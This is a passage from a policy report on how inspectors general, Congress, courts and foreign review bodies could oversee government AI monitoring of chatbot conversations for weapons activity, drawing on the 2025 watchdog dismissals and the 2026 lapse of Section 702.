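| Energy | Nuclear red-teaming and indicators | Nobody, under the act |
| Commerce | Civilian model testing and export controls | Nobody, under the act |

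Officials can't block an inspector general's review or report without Congress finding out. The Director of National Intelligence must send reasons to the intelligence committees within seven days. At the Justice Department, the Attorney General gives written reasons to the inspector general, who has 30 days to pass them to Congress. Officials have rarely used this power. In 1998 Attorney General Janet Reno delayed the publication of a report on alleged links between the CIA, Nicaraguan rebels and cocaine dealers for about six months because of law enforcement concerns. But the threat of a block may persuade an inspector general to narrow a review informally, which nobody has to report to Congress.

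A department head would have the strongest case for blocking an inspector's review while an operation was under way. Some oversight laws contain an ongoing-operations exclusion, which bars a review until the operation ends. But a programme that scans conversations every day is always under way, so an inspector might never be able to review it. Congress could make each block expire after, say, 60 days unless the department head renews it with new reasons.

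### What inspectors have achieved

In *Protecting Rights from Within?* (2013), Stanford law professor Shirin Sinnar examined major inspector general reviews conducted after the attacks of 11 September 2001. The best of them revealed a great deal about secret practices, found violations that no court had examined and led agencies to change their rules. They were much less successful at getting relief for victims or holding senior officials accountable, and they rarely settled disputes about what rights people had.

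In one set of reviews, the Justice Department's inspector general examined the treatment of 762 foreigners detained on immigration charges after the September 11 attacks. He found that the FBI took months to clear many of them and that guards at a Brooklyn jail had abused some. Jail officials said most of the relevant videotapes no longer existed, but the inspector general's staff found more than 300. The department changed some of its procedures. The detainees had to sue for compensation, and in 2017 the Supreme Court rejected most of their claims against senior officials.

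In 2007 the Justice Department's inspector general reported that FBI staff had sent phone companies more than 700 letters that cited an emergency and asked for customers' records immediately. Often there was no emergency, and the subpoenas promised in the letters didn't exist. The FBI banned the letters. AI developers may hand over prompts under a similar emergency exception, so an inspector should compare each claimed emergency with what investigators knew at the time.

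The CIA's inspector general reported in 2004 that some interrogators had gone beyond the techniques their superiors had approved. The public did not see a substantial version of the report until 2009. In the meantime, the CIA's director ordered an inquiry into the inspector general's office, a step that could discourage further critical reports.

Sinnar concludes that inspectors general can supplement courts and legislatures but can't replace them. Her cases suggest that in AI monitoring, an inspector general could probably get the FBI to fix a bad flagging rule, but a chemist who lost a job because of that rule would need someone else's help.

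### Several departments, several inspectors

When inspectors general each review only their own department, they may miss errors in a case that spans several. Suppose the NSA intercepts a message from a foreign engineer and passes it to the FBI, which finds an American biologist among his contacts. The Energy Department advises that a phrase in the message might refer to uranium, and the Commerce Department looks into chips that the biologist's employer bought. Homeland Security then questions the biologist at an airport. Five inspectors general could each find that their department followed its rules, but they would not necessarily notice that the case rested on one mistranslated phrase, or that a correction reached only two of the five departments. The NSA also has its own inspector general, and the intelligence community's inspector general covers programmes that span several agencies.

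The simplest solution is to put one existing inspector general in charge. Congress has done this for overseas military operations, where a lead inspector general coordinates the work of the inspectors at the Defense Department, the State Department and the US foreign aid agency. A lead inspector can start quickly and gives people one place to complain. But an inspector from the Defense Department may know little about export licences, and may have no right to open another department's files without help from that department's inspector.

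In a joint review, inspectors general each use their own legal access and write one report together. In 2008, Congress ordered a joint review of President Bush's wiretapping programme. Five inspectors general took part and published an unclassified summary a year later. Several central figures, including former Attorney General John Ashcroft and former CIA director George Tenet, declined interviews. A 2015 law on sharing information about cyber threats also requires a regular joint report from seven inspectors general, including those at Commerce, Defense, Energy, Homeland Security and Justice. That report covers hacking rather than weapons, but it involves nearly all the offices that AI monitoring would need. Joint reviews are slow because each department checks the draft for its own secrets.

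Congress could instead create a special inspector general for the whole programme, as it did for reconstruction in Iraq and Afghanistan. A special inspector general could hire biologists from the start and follow a case through every department. But setting up an office and getting security clearances for its staff would take a year or more, and Congress would have to pass a law describing a programme whose details are secret. The President could also disable all the oversight by dismissing one person.

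A joint review with a named lead seems the best default. It can use existing access rights, and if one inspector is fired or blocked, the others can continue. For this to work, departments should keep the same code number on a flag wherever it goes, so that inspectors can follow it.

### The dismissals of January 2025

On 24 January 2025, in the first week of his second term, President Trump dismissed 17 inspectors general, including those at the Defense and Energy departments. The inspectors general at Justice and Homeland Security kept their posts. The White House sent two-sentence emails citing "changing priorities", according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Storch v. Hegseth*, and the departments cut off the dismissed inspectors' access to devices, networks and buildings.

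A president may dismiss an inspector general, but must give Congress 30 days' notice and "detailed and case-specific reasons", Law & Crime explains. Congress tightened the rules in 2022, after President Trump removed inspectors general in his first term citing little more than lost confidence. In January 2025 he dismissed inspectors general without giving the required notice or reasons.

Eight of the inspectors sued. In September 2025 Judge Ana Reyes found it "obvious" that the President had broken the law but refused to reinstate them, according to Government Executive's *Fired watchdogs can’t be reinstated despite Trump’s ‘obvious’ law breaking, court decides* (2025). She reasoned that losing 30 days of work wasn't the irreparable harm needed to justify such an order, and that the President could give proper notice and dismiss them all again. She paused the rest of the case until the Supreme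 Court decided a related one. In July 2026, after that decision, she told both sides to prepare for summary judgment, in which a judge decides a case without a trial. By then the President had long since nominated successors to several of the inspectors, though they may still win back pay.

The 30-day notice period therefore does little to protect an inspector's job, but it could do more to protect a review. In that time an inspector can brief a deputy, secure copies of the evidence and tell Congress what remains to be done. In an AI monitoring programme, the evidence may include a version of a classifier that the agency replaces the following week. Because an inspector who loses access overnight can do none of this, inspectors should keep an up-to-date handover file with a career deputy from the first day of a review.

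A government can also weaken inspectors without dismissing them. In October 2025, good-government groups and lawmakers from both parties feared that moves by Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth and budget director Russell Vought would discourage whistleblowers and watchdogs, according to *Hegseth, Vought actions heighten fears about inspector-general independence* (Newhouse, 2025). Vought's office had just withheld money from the council that coordinates the inspectors general, which they would likely ask for help with a joint review.

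### The privacy board

The Privacy and Civil Liberties Oversight Board (PCLOB) was meant to be more independent of the agencies. Its five members, some of them part-time, serve staggered six-year terms, and no more than three can belong to the same party. They can see classified records across the executive branch and publish reports on surveillance programmes. The board cannot stop a programme, and it needs the Attorney General's help to subpoena people outside the government.

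The board also reviews only action against terrorism, so it could examine a search for a terrorist group making nerve agent but might have no authority over the monitoring of a foreign state's weapons scientists. Congress would have to add proliferation to the board's remit for it to review both.

The board can currently do very little about either. In January 2025 the White House told the board's three Democratic members to resign or be fired, leaving one member. EPIC (2025), a privacy group, noted that the board needs at least three members for a quorum. Travis LeBlanc and Edward Felten, whom Trump had nominated in his first term, refused to resign and sued. The third Democrat, Sharon Bradford Franklin, did not join the case, as Nextgov reported in *Judge overturns firing of Democrats on intelligence and privacy oversight body* (2025).

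The case depends partly on whether Congress meant to let the President remove board members at will. The board's statute doesn't mention removal. When Congress created the board in 2004, it was part of the Executive Office of the President, and its members served at the President's pleasure. One of them, Lanny Davis, resigned in 2007 after the White House edited the board's first report. That year Congress moved the board out of the Executive Office, gave members fixed terms and deleted the language about serving at the President's pleasure. The deletion would have achieved little if the President could still dismiss members at will.

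Judge Reggie Walton accepted this reasoning in May 2025 and ordered the two men reinstated. He wrote that unlimited power to dismiss members would make them "beholden to the very authority" they oversee, according to The Record's *Firings of intelligence oversight board members were illegal, judge rules*. The Justice Department argued on appeal that Congress wouldn't have left such an important limit on removal implicit when it was already rewriting the statute, according to the brief quoted in MLex's *US DOJ tells appeals court Congress did not grant PCLOB members removal* (2025).

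In July 2025 a panel of the D.C. Circuit, the federal appeals court in Washington, suspended Walton's order. The court's *LeBlanc v. United States Privacy and Civil Liberties Oversight Board* (2025) explains that Congress must use very clear language to limit the President's power to remove officials. Courts have sometimes inferred a limit for officials who decide cases as judges do, but the board only analyses and advises. The court later put the appeal on hold to wait for the Supreme Court.

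The court heard argument in November 2026. *Privacy Board Dems Say Congress Blocked Firing By Trump* (Mathur-Ashton, 2026) reports that the members' lawyer again relied on the board's move out of the President's office and the deleted clause. The court appears not to have ruled by early December. Even if the members win, the board might not be revived, because Felten's term ended in January 2026, including the extra year he could serve while awaiting a successor. LeBlanc's term runs until January 2028, but he and the one member who was not dismissed would still be one short of a quorum.

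### Whether Congress can protect a watchdog

If the courts decide that Congress protected the board's members from dismissal, they must also decide whether the Constitution allows that protection. The leading case is now *Trump v. Slaughter* (2026), in which the Supreme Court held by six votes to three that the President could dismiss a member of the Federal Trade Commission, a consumer and competition regulator, without giving a reason. The decision overruled a 1935 precedent that had protected such officials.

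The argument for letting the President dismiss watchdogs is that the Constitution gives executive power to the President alone. He needs subordinates because he can't carry out every law himself, and voters can hold him responsible for his subordinates' actions only if he can dismiss them. An unelected watchdog that nobody can remove could obstruct a lawful search for a weapon without having to answer to voters.

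Justice Sotomayor's dissent points out that the Constitution doesn't mention removal, that the founders disagreed about it, and that Congress had been creating independent agencies since 1887. The case for presidential control is even weaker for secret monitoring, because voters can't punish a President for a programme they don't know about. They rely on overseers to find abuses and tell Congress, and an overseer who can be fired for a critical report has a reason to soften it.

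*Slaughter* may leave room for an exception. The Court based its decision on the commission's powers to make rules, judge cases and sue companies, and noted that powers "of an investigative and informative nature" may simply assist Congress. The Congressional Research Service's *Trump v. Slaughter and the Future of For-Cause Removal Protections* (2026) highlights the Court's statement that an agency exercises executive power when it carries out a law against private parties. The PCLOB doesn't carry out laws against private parties. Its lack of power hurt its members in the appeals court, because they weren't judges, but it might help them under *Slaughter*. However, the board is in the executive branch and also advises the President, so the government can answer that he is entitled to choose his own advisers.

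Congress could remove one uncertainty by explicitly barring dismissal without cause, although the courts might strike that rule down. It could also place the watchdog in the legislative branch. Democracy Docket's *Shattering decades of precedent, Supreme Court expands Trump’s dismissal powers* reports that the Court wrote that Congress may create independent agencies to help with its own functions but can't "foist" them on the President.

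The Congressional Research Service suggests that Congress could restrain agencies by requiring a quorum before they act. A quorum rule would limit what a regulator can do to people, but it weakens a watchdog's check on the government. As the experience of the Privacy and Civil Liberties Oversight Board (PCLOB) shows, a President can stop the oversight by removing enough members, while the surveillance continues. A better rule for watchdogs would let a single remaining member finish reviews and publish reports.

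### Inspectors in Britain and Canada

In Britain, the Investigatory Powers Commissioner is a senior judge whose office approves many surveillance warrants and inspects how agencies use them. Officials must give the inspectors the documents and help they need, including access to computer systems. A panel of technology experts advises the Commissioner. The Prime Minister publishes the Commissioner's annual report and may remove sensitive passages after consulting the Commissioner, but must tell Parliament whether anything has been removed. If an agency makes a serious error that significantly harms someone, the Commissioner must tell that person when the public interest requires it, a duty that no US inspector general has.

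Britain's Investigatory Powers Commissioner must avoid jeopardising an operation, but the Commissioner decides what would jeopardise it. In the United States, the head of the department under review may make that decision. The Prime Minister normally needs a vote in both Houses of Parliament to remove the Commissioner. Congress couldn't simply copy this rule for an official with executive power, because the Supreme Court held in 1926 that the President didn't need the Senate's consent to dismiss a postmaster.

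British inspectors can still miss serious problems. In 2019 MI5, the domestic intelligence agency, told the Commissioner about serious failures in how it stored and deleted intercepted data. Some people inside MI5 had known of problems for years, but earlier inspections had concentrated on warrants and missed the problems in the computer systems. An inspector of AI monitoring could make the same mistake by checking every authorisation without tracing where copies of the conversations went.

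Canada has dealt with the jurisdiction problem more directly. Its domestic intelligence service and signals intelligence agency used to have separate reviewers, and neither could follow a case into the other's agency. In 2019 Canada replaced them with the National Security and Intelligence Review Agency (NSIRA), which can review national security work in any federal department. NSIRA chooses its own subjects and can see almost everything, including legal advice, but not confidential Cabinet papers. It employs engineers and computer scientists. Its annual report goes to Parliament, and it publishes edited versions of individual reviews, often with the agencies' replies. Members serve for up to five years, and the government can't dismiss them merely because it dislikes a report.

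A legal right of access hasn't always been enough. In its early years, NSIRA complained that the signals agency, the Communications Security Establishment, was slow to provide information and wouldn't let reviewers search its files directly. A reviewer who has to ask for each document depends on the agency to identify what is relevant and hand it over.

Canada's model seems better than Britain's for overseeing AI monitoring. A single Canadian body can follow a flag from the interception to the airport, and it doesn't have to inspect warrants that its own colleagues approved. Britain's duty to inform victims would be a useful addition.

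### What an inspector of AI monitoring needs

Most inspectors' offices employ auditors and lawyers, who can tell whether an analyst recorded a reason but not whether the reason makes scientific sense. A biologist can see that a question about keeping a virus stable in a freezer is routine, while the same question about an aerosol needs closer review. A machine-learning engineer can check whether a new version of a classifier flags more people, even if the official threshold stayed the same. The PCLOB had one member with technical expertise, the computer scientist Felten, until the dismissals.

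Few people have both the skills for these reviews and a security clearance. Many of the biologists work in government biodefence, and the engineers can earn far more at the companies whose models they would examine. The inspectors general could share a small group of experts, cleared in advance, instead of competing for them. No one should review a classifier they helped to build or a laboratory where they recently worked.

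The inspector's staff also need to search the logs themselves. If they ask the agency for all flags involving licensed laboratories, and its records of laboratory licences are poor, it will return an incomplete list even when acting in good faith. With direct access, the staff can look for the missing flags by searching for email addresses or scientific terms. The agency should log these searches too, because inspectors can misuse private conversations as easily as analysts can, but programme staff shouldn't be able to see what the inspector's staff are searching for.

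Inspectors should have authority to run test cases, because even complete logs don't show how the system would treat someone who hasn't used it yet. They could invent 400 conversations about ordinary vaccine research and have translators put each one into Farsi. If the classifier flags 12 of the English versions and 60 of the Farsi ones, it has a serious language bias, and the inspectors have found it without reading a real person's messages. A biologist could add disguised weapons questions, kept on classified systems, to find out what the classifier misses.

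The inspector could also add invented cases to the analysts' queue without warning. An official outside the programme would need a sealed list of these cases, so that someone could stop an analyst who was about to refer one to the FBI.

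## Review by legislatures

Congress can change the law that permits the monitoring and cut off its funding. An inspector can show that a classifier flags too many Farsi speakers, but can't do either of these things. In roughly this order, Congress passes a statute, receives notice of what agencies do under it, questions officials in private, sets the budget, publishes what it can and, if the law has an expiry date, decides whether to renew it.

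### Statutes and duties to inform

Congress passes its laws in public, which makes it awkward to legislate on a secret programme. It partly avoids this problem by attaching a classified annex to its annual intelligence bill. An annex suits spending figures and technical details, but members outside the intelligence committees have to visit a secure room to read it, and probably few do. The rules on whom an agency may monitor therefore belong in the public text.

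Three sections of the National Security Act, 50 U.S.C. 3091 to 3093, already require the executive to tell Congress about intelligence work. Under section 3091, the President must keep the House and Senate intelligence committees "fully and currently informed" of intelligence activities, including significant ones that haven't started yet, and must promptly report illegal ones. The activities don't need the committees' approval. Section 3092 puts a similar duty on the Director of National Intelligence and the head of every department involved in intelligence, and requires them to hand over material the committees request. It applies to all intelligence activities except covert action, which has its own rules in section 3093.

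This law defines covert action as a secret effort to influence events abroad, and excludes activities whose main purpose is to acquire intelligence. Reading a foreign chemist's chatbot conversations is therefore collection, however secret it is, and sections 3091 and 3092 apply. An agency that secretly altered the model to give the chemist wrong answers would probably be taking covert action, which the President would first have to approve in a written finding.

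The distinction between covert action and intelligence collection affects how many legislators are informed. In extraordinary circumstances, the President may limit notice of a covert action to the "Gang of Eight", the party leaders in both chambers and the senior member from each party on the two intelligence committees. The President must give reasons, and within 180 days must either inform the other committee members or explain why notice is still limited. Section 3092 has no such procedure for collection. Under its vaguer clause, officials must have "due regard" for protecting sensitive sources and methods, and agencies have used this to brief only the committees' leaders.

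President Bush's wiretapping programme collected communications, and Senator Jay Rockefeller was one of the few members of Congress who were told about it. In 2003 he wrote by hand to Vice President Cheney that he couldn't evaluate the programme because he was neither a technician nor a lawyer and couldn't consult his staff. A senator briefed privately on a weapons classifier today would have the same difficulty, so Congress should insist that its own cleared engineer and lawyer attend even the most restricted briefings.

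Other kinds of secret work go to different committees.

| Activity | Main duty to inform | Who hears | When |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reading foreign users' conversations | 50 U.S.C. 3091 and 3092 | Intelligence committees | In advance, if it is significant |
| Altering a model to mislead a foreign weapons programme | 50 U.S.C. 3093 | Intelligence committees, or the Gang of Eight | Normally in advance |
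| A military cyberattack on a foreign laboratory | 10 U.S.C. 395 and 484 | Defence committees | Within 48 hours if it is sensitive, otherwise quarterly |
| Hiding trackers in chip shipments | No comparable duty | Committees on justice, trade or foreign affairs | Usually when they ask |

The split between intelligence and military reporting is a problem because the same people may do both kinds of work. The NSA belongs to the Defense Department and has long shared a director with Cyber Command, which carries out military cyberattacks. If the NSA monitors a laboratory and Cyber Command then attacks its network, one set of committees hears about the monitoring and another hears about the attack. It's possible that neither set would learn that a mistaken flag led to both. It is less clear which reporting channel covers the NSA's classified model tests under Executive Order 14409, since testing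 a company's product isn't obviously an intelligence activity.

Officials also decide what counts as "significant". In 2009 the CIA's new director told the committees about a counterterrorism programme that the agency had kept from them for eight years. Some officials argued that they had nothing to report because the programme had never become fully operational. An agency could say the same about a classifier in a permanent pilot phase. A law on AI monitoring should therefore require notice when an official signs the authorisation, whatever the agency calls the programme.

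### Notice of operations still under way

Few other countries give legislators even this much. *Democratic Accountability for Autonomous Systems* (Malik, Nayak and colleagues, 2026) examined oversight bodies in six democracies to find which could lawfully be notified of a particular operation while it was under way. The paper covers autonomous cyber weapons, which can attack without a person approving each attack, and proposes that governments notify a legislative body within 72 hours of authorising one. It scored each body on five criteria: a legal right to classified material, the power to compel officials to provide it, private sessions, public findings, and a remit that covers AI or cyber operations.

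Five of the six bodies had some legal claim to classified material and could meet in private, but the laws that grant access to secrets often exclude particular operations. Malik and colleagues concluded that at most one of the six, the US intelligence committees, could receive the notice they propose, and only for operations under intelligence law. They attribute this to a bargain in which governments agreed to share secrets if legislators promised not to second-guess operations in progress.

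The second column of this table gives the obstacles they found, and the third applies the same laws to AI monitoring.

| Body | Obstacle to notice of a cyber operation | Likely position on AI monitoring |
|---|---|---|
| Britain's Intelligence and Security Committee | It and the Prime Minister must agree that the operation is over | Same obstacle for a particular search |
| US intelligence committees | Military operations go to other committees | Entitled to notice of significant collection |
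| India's Standing Committee on Defence | No legal right to classified briefings | Same obstacle |
| Germany's Parliamentary Oversight Panel | Its remit leaves out the armed forces' cyber units | Better placed, since it oversees the intelligence services |
| France's parliamentary intelligence delegation | The law excludes current operations and the government's instructions about them | Same obstacle |
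| Australia's joint intelligence committee | The law excludes particular operations, whether past, current or planned | Same obstacle, even after a search ends |

Canada wasn't among the six, but Malik and colleagues prefer its version of the ongoing-operations exclusion. A committee of Canadian parliamentarians, separate from the expert agency NSIRA, may review any national security activity unless it is still under way and the minister decides that a review would harm national security. The minister must give the committee reasons, and the committee may review the activity once it ends. Malik and colleagues would also require that the committee be sent the authorisation at the start, so that somebody outside the executive has a copy even if the review has to wait.

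They scored the laws themselves by reading the statutes. To check their scores, they had three separate instances of a language model score the same laws. The three instances agreed on 30 of 36 answers, but they matched the human scores exactly only 53% of the time, and their scores were usually lower when they differed. All three found that only the United States clearly qualified. Their agreement is weaker support than agreement among three independent lawyers would be, because copies of a model tend to misread a law in the same way.

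Some of the scoring also looks wrong. The paper scores Germany's panel as having no power to compel evidence, although German law lets it demand files and question intelligence staff. On US military reporting, it relies on the quarterly cyber briefings and omits section 395, which requires written notice of sensitive cyber operations within 48 hours. Neither mistake changes the main finding, since section 395 notices go to the defence committees after the event. British law is also a little more flexible than the paper suggests. The Prime Minister can ask the committee to examine a live operation, and agencies can volunteer information about one, but the committee cannot require either.

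More importantly, much AI monitoring would be a standing programme. In 2015 Britain's committee published a long review of bulk interception by GCHQ, the signals intelligence agency, while the interception continued. It could do so because it examined the capability and its rules. Excluding ongoing operations from review might therefore stop legislators from asking about one chemist but not about a classifier's error rate, unless the government calls the whole programme an operation. The law should say that only a specific investigation counts as one. Canada's rule needs the same change, since a standing programme never ends. If each authorisation counted as a separate operation and lasted no more than a year, the bar on review would lift within a year.

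### Hearings, budgets and reports

An agency chooses what to put in a written notice. Malik and colleagues argue that officials can easily write a misleading summary but will struggle to keep a false story consistent under questioning, so legislators should be able to interview the staff who reviewed the operation. They say they know of no direct test of this idea in secret oversight, but it still seems sensible for AI monitoring. An agency head can truthfully describe the policy without knowing how the software works, so legislators may need the engineer who set the flagging threshold to explain why it changed.

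These hearings have to be closed, because an open one may mislead the public even when the questioner knows the truth. At an open hearing in March 2013, Senator Ron Wyden asked the Director of National Intelligence, James Clapper, whether the NSA collected any type of data on millions of Americans. Clapper said it did not, at least not wittingly. Wyden knew from classified briefings that the answer was false but couldn't say so without revealing the programme. The public found out three months later, when Edward Snowden leaked documents about it.

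If officials won't change a programme, Congress can refuse to fund it. In 2003 it cut off funding for Total Information Awareness, a Pentagon project that aimed to find terrorists, including people preparing biological attacks, by searching large amounts of personal data. But lawmakers let some of the research continue for foreign intelligence under a classified annex, and parts of it moved to other agencies under new names. A funding ban should therefore specify the activity it forbids, not just the office or project. AI monitoring may also cost too little for lawmakers to notice, since a dozen staff with a classifier could scan more conversations than thousands of analysts could read.

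Public reports let outsiders judge both the agency and its overseers, but the executive controls much of the timing. According to Banner and Backbone's *Is a Must-Pass Bill the Only Way to Renew Section 702?*, officials sent Congress four successive compliance reports on Section 702 without declassifying any of them, and missed a September deadline to release a court opinion on the search filters. When a committee writes its own report, it has to negotiate over which secrets it can publish. The Senate intelligence committee began investigating the CIA's interrogation programme in 2009 and published only a summary, at the end of 2014. During the dispute over that report, CIA employees improperly searched computers that the committee's staff were using.

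### Patrols and alarms

Legislators may not use these powers much. "Congressional Oversight Overlooked", a 1984 article by the political scientists Mathew McCubbins and Thomas Schwartz, distinguishes two ways of supervising an agency. In police-patrol oversight, legislators look for problems themselves by examining a sample of the agency's work. In fire-alarm oversight, they give citizens and interest groups the means to notice problems and complain, and then respond to the complaints.

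McCubbins and Schwartz argued that legislators sensibly prefer responding to alarms over patrolling for problems themselves. Legislators who patrol spend most of their time on things that have gone right, and still miss many that have gone wrong. With an alarm, other people do the searching, and the legislator gets the credit for helping someone who is already upset. This argument works well for problems like late pension payments, but it fails for covert monitoring because nobody knows to complain.

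Congress can act quickly when press reports alert it to a problem. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) describes the response to reports about Nvidia and Megaspeed, a Singapore data centre company accused of helping restricted chips reach China. Within weeks, House Democrats had opened an inquiry, both chambers had scheduled testimony, and the chair of the House Foreign Affairs Committee had released licensing records showing that the Commerce Department had approved nearly 880,000 chips for Chinese buyers. Reporters and committees could discuss most of this export-control dispute openly. Few of those legislators would have heard about similar failures in a classified programme to find weapons scientists.

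Amy Zegart, who studies intelligence agencies, blames Congress for much of the weakness in secret oversight. In *Eyes on Spies* (2011) she argues that the work wins few votes, because constituents can't see it and few organised groups reward it. Members also find it hard to become experts. When she wrote, House rules removed most members from the intelligence committee after eight years. The appropriations committees hold most of the power over funding, so an agency that dislikes what the intelligence committee wants can seek support from them instead. Congress could change these arrangements, but each change would take power from some of its members.

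House committees also compete for jurisdiction over AI. Lau and colleagues report that some incoming committee leaders lobbied in November against a special panel on AI because they wanted to protect their own jurisdictions. Members of both parties formed an AI Safety and Innovation Caucus, which plans to respond quickly when AI systems malfunction. But a caucus is a voluntary group that can't issue subpoenas, so it can't do an intelligence committee's job.

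A fixed schedule could make routine reviews less dependent on legislators' enthusiasm. The law could require the intelligence committees to examine 200 randomly chosen flags each year, with help from the Government Accountability Office, and to publish the date they finished. Voters could then tell whether the review had been done without learning what was in the flags.

### The Church Committee

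Congress has carried out one very large review of intelligence agencies. In December 1974, *The New York Times* reported that the CIA had spied illegally on Americans who opposed the Vietnam War. The next month, the Senate voted 82 to 4 to create a temporary investigative committee under Senator Frank Church. The committee had a large staff and the power to demand documents, and it questioned hundreds of witnesses over about 15 months.

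The committee's findings went far beyond the newspaper's story. It found that the FBI had tried to destroy Martin Luther King's reputation and had sent him an anonymous letter that he understood as urging him to kill himself. It also described how three telegraph companies had given the NSA and its predecessors copies of millions of telegrams without warrants from 1945 to 1975. An AI developer that secretly passed conversations to the government would be doing much the same thing. The committee's first public hearings concerned shellfish toxin, a biological weapon. CIA staff had kept about 11 grams of it, enough to kill thousands of people, despite President Nixon's order to destroy such weapons.

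Church's inquiry is a partial counterexample to the idea that legislators will never invest in secret oversight. It began with an alarm in the press, soon after Watergate had made voters suspicious of the executive, and it gave Church national attention as he prepared to run for president. By then the telegram programme had lasted 30 years. McCubbins and Schwartz's theory can explain why the inquiry started, but not why it continued after it had answered the original complaint. This was probably partly because the inquiry was temporary and had its own staff, so it didn't need to stay on good terms with the agencies.

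The committee's work had lasting results. The Senate created a permanent intelligence committee in 1976, the House followed in 1977, and Congress passed FISA in 1978. The permanent committees made regular inspections possible, but they need the agencies' cooperation year after year, which may make them slower to confront the agencies.

### The lapse of Section 702

An expiry date prompts review even if no one raises an alarm, because the law ends unless legislators act. Congress gave Section 702 a repeal date when it created the power in 2008, according to the Congressional Research Service's *FISA Section 702 and the 2024 Reforming Intelligence and Securing America Act* (2025). Congress had always renewed the law before 2026. The main dispute in 2026 was whether the FBI should need a warrant to search the collected data for an American's messages.

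In April 2026, House Republican leaders tried to pass a five-year renewal and then an 18-month renewal without changes, but both failed the same night. After blocking a vote on a warrant requirement, they settled for a ten-day extension, according to Newsmax's *Trump Signs 10-Day FISA Fix After House GOP Revolt* (2026). On 29 April, the House voted 235 to 191 for a three-year renewal. The bill did not require warrants, but it would have required FBI lawyers to approve searches for Americans' information and made misuse punishable by up to five years in prison. KIOS's *House extends a controversial spy tool, but Senate path is unclear* (2026) reported that the bill also contained an unrelated ban on a digital dollar, which the Senate's Republican leader had already rejected. Congress then moved the expiry date to 12 June.

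The leaders of the Senate intelligence committee seemed close to a three-year deal at the start of June. President Trump then chose Bill Pulte, a housing regulator with no intelligence experience, as acting Director of National Intelligence. Democrats accused Pulte of using confidential information against the President's opponents and said they would let the law lapse. On 5 June, the Senate refused by 52 to 47 to take up a renewal, according to The Spokesman-Review's *FISA reauthorization stalls in early-morning Senate vote*. Seven Republicans voted with the Democrats, some because they wanted privacy reforms.

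On 11 June a three-week extension of Section 702 failed in the House by 198 votes to 218. It needed a two-thirds majority under the procedure that leaders had chosen, according to Townhall's *Foreign Surveillance Vote Fails in House Despite Trump's Push for Extension* (2026). Wyden blocked a similar attempt in the Senate the same day, and Section 702 lapsed at the end of 12 June.

Collection didn't stop, because a transition clause keeps existing court approvals and orders to companies in force until they expire. The FISC had approved a year of collection in March. Companies must still comply, and the court can hold them in contempt if they refuse, according to the Congressional Research Service. *The restoration of FISA Section 702 and the warrant dispute* (2026) points out that the court's order is secret, so the usual end date, 17 March 2027, was calculated by the Brennan Center for Justice,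 an advocacy group. Once the approval expires, the government would generally need a court order for each target unless a new law is passed. It could probably get one for a known foreign weapons trafficker, but many of the nearly 350,000 current targets wouldn't meet the standard.

After the November elections gave Democrats control of both chambers from January, some supporters of Section 702 hurried to renew it before then. Baratta (2026), in *Intelligence Hawks Plot to Sneak Through Warrantless Spying*, reported a Republican senator's plan to attach it to the annual defence bill, which Congress nearly always passes. Senator Mark Warner, the intelligence committee's senior Democrat, said that renewal this year would have to be part of a larger bill. Guariglia (2026), in *Mass Surveillance Is Too Important to Shove into Must-Pass Bill*, opposed the idea on behalf of the Electronic Frontier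 Foundation, one of 27 groups that had asked leaders to keep Section 702 out of the defence bill. The groups objected that members who wanted a warrant rule could show their support for it only by voting against the whole defence bill.

Congress had not renewed the law by 4 December. The Senate's Republican leader had started the procedure for a package that would fund the government and might include the defence bill, but Richman (2026), in *Thune Kicks Off Process For Senate Vote On Megabill That Includes NDAA*, reported that negotiators were still working on the text. It was therefore unclear whether the package would include Section 702. Lawmakers also worried that the defence bill might fail for the first time in decades, according to Jewish Insider's *So much to do, so little time* (2026).

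### Whether the expiry date gave Congress leverage

People who think expiry dates work can point to earlier renewals. *Trump Backs Section 702 Reauthorization After Once Calling To 'KILL FISA'* (Reason, 2026) reports that Representative Jim Himes, the senior Democrat on the House intelligence committee, credits the 2024 renewal with 56 reforms. The FBI's reported searches for Americans' information fell from 119,383 in 2022 to 5,518 in 2024, then rose to 7,413 in 2025. About half of that fall came before the 2024 law, but the FBI was tightening its rules as a renewal vote approached, so the deadline may still have helped. In 2026 the deadline brought concessions in the House bill, and hours after the House vote Trump named a more conventional candidate for permanent intelligence director, Jay Clayton. Wyden told Sledge (*Establishment Dems Want to Renew Trump’s Domestic Spy Powers Before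 New Congress*, 2026) that he had never felt so close to real reform.

Sceptics can point to the same history, in which a warrant amendment failed on a 212-212 tie in 2024 and leaders kept it from a vote in April 2026. Renewal can also enlarge a power. Goitein (2026), of the Brennan Center, told Congress that the 2024 law greatly widened the range of companies that the government can compel to help. She added that the FBI doesn't track all its searches, so the real number may be much higher than reported. In June 2026, the Democrats' most immediate demand was over who would run the intelligence agencies, and the warrant rule became only part of the argument.

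Clayton, by then the director, testified in November that the lapse had not substantially reduced the number of foreign communications collected, Banner and Backbone reports. He still wanted a quick renewal because companies might stop cooperating. Supporters of the law also worry that officials won't get new court orders before March. Goitein replies that filing for new approvals keeps the old ones in force until the court rules. If she is right, the government might be able to delay the real deadline further, though it's unclear how that would work once the underlying law has lapsed.

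So far the deadline has done more to help Congress block renewal of Section 702 than to help it reform the law. It let an unusual coalition stop renewal, but the members who wanted a warrant rule couldn't force a vote on it. Himes expects the next Congress to write "a very different 702". If it does, the lapse will be part of the reason, along with the election that changed the majority.

A law on AI monitoring could have a stronger expiry clause. It could end new targeting on the expiry date but allow 60 days to finish investigations that a judge considers urgent. A lapse would then have consequences for the agency without forcing it to abandon a search for a pathogen. The law could also require the agency to publish its error rates and compliance reports six months before the expiry date, so that legislators would know what they were renewing and have time to propose changes before the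 vote became an emergency.

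## Review by courts

Judges decide whether an agency may monitor a particular chemist, and whether she deserves compensation if the agency was wrong about her. Congress can end a surveillance programme, but it doesn't decide individual cases. Federal judges hold office for life, so a President can't dismiss a judge over a ruling he dislikes, though he can dismiss an inspector general. But judges rule only on cases that are brought to them, and the government brings nearly all the cases about covert monitoring.

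### Approving a target or approving the rules

The Chief Justice chooses the FISC's 11 judges from the ordinary federal courts for terms of up to seven years. One judge usually decides each application.

For an individual FISA order, the judge reads a file that sets out the government's case against one target. An order against a US person lasts at most 90 days, after which the government must apply again to continue the surveillance.

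Under Section 702, the judge doesn't see a file on each target, because analysts choose the targets. Each year the court reviews only whether the certifications and the rules for targeting, searching and minimisation satisfy the statute and the Fourth Amendment. It learns about individual targets mostly when the Justice Department reports a mistake.

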